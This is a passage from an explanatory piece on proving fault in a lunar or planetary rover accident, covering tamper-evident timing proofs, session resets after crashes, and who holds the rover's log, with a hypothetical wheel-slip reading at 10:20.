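Condrey's argument assumes that each calculation also includes a person's unpredictable keystroke timings, which a rover does not have. Without unpredictable input, an attacker with a faster computer could calculate two weeks of checkpoints in advance and make up the events later. Noise from the rover's sensors might work instead, but only if the attacker could neither predict nor choose it, and nobody has tested that. In the model of how often the system fails, a crash during a loss of contact forces a new session, because an attacker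 could otherwise replay old stored data. A new session needs a new random number from the verifier, so if the verifier were on Earth, a crash on the second day would prevent the rover from producing this kind of evidence until contact resumed. B's relay could supply the number instead, if A and D both accepted it as a verifier.

### Who holds the record

The International Institute of Space Law working group observes that fault in space has been hard to prove mainly because claimants could not get adequate evidence. Signed logs do not change this if the defendant holds the only copy. D has to prove that A was at fault, but the record of what rover 2 did that morning is stored on A's rover.

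The parties can deal with this before launch. A's government could make it a condition of approval that the rover send encrypted copies of its log to B's relay and that A release the key after an accident. The agencies could also agree that a missing stretch of the log counts against whoever should have kept it. A would then have a reason to keep the recorder working, though it might lose a case it deserved to win because of a hardware failure that wasn't its fault.

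With such a copy, D could show that rover 2 recorded a slip of 42 percent at 10:20 and kept driving, against A's own rules. If the sensor had reported 12 percent, the log would support A, and D would need other evidence, such as deep wheel tracks in its station's photographs.
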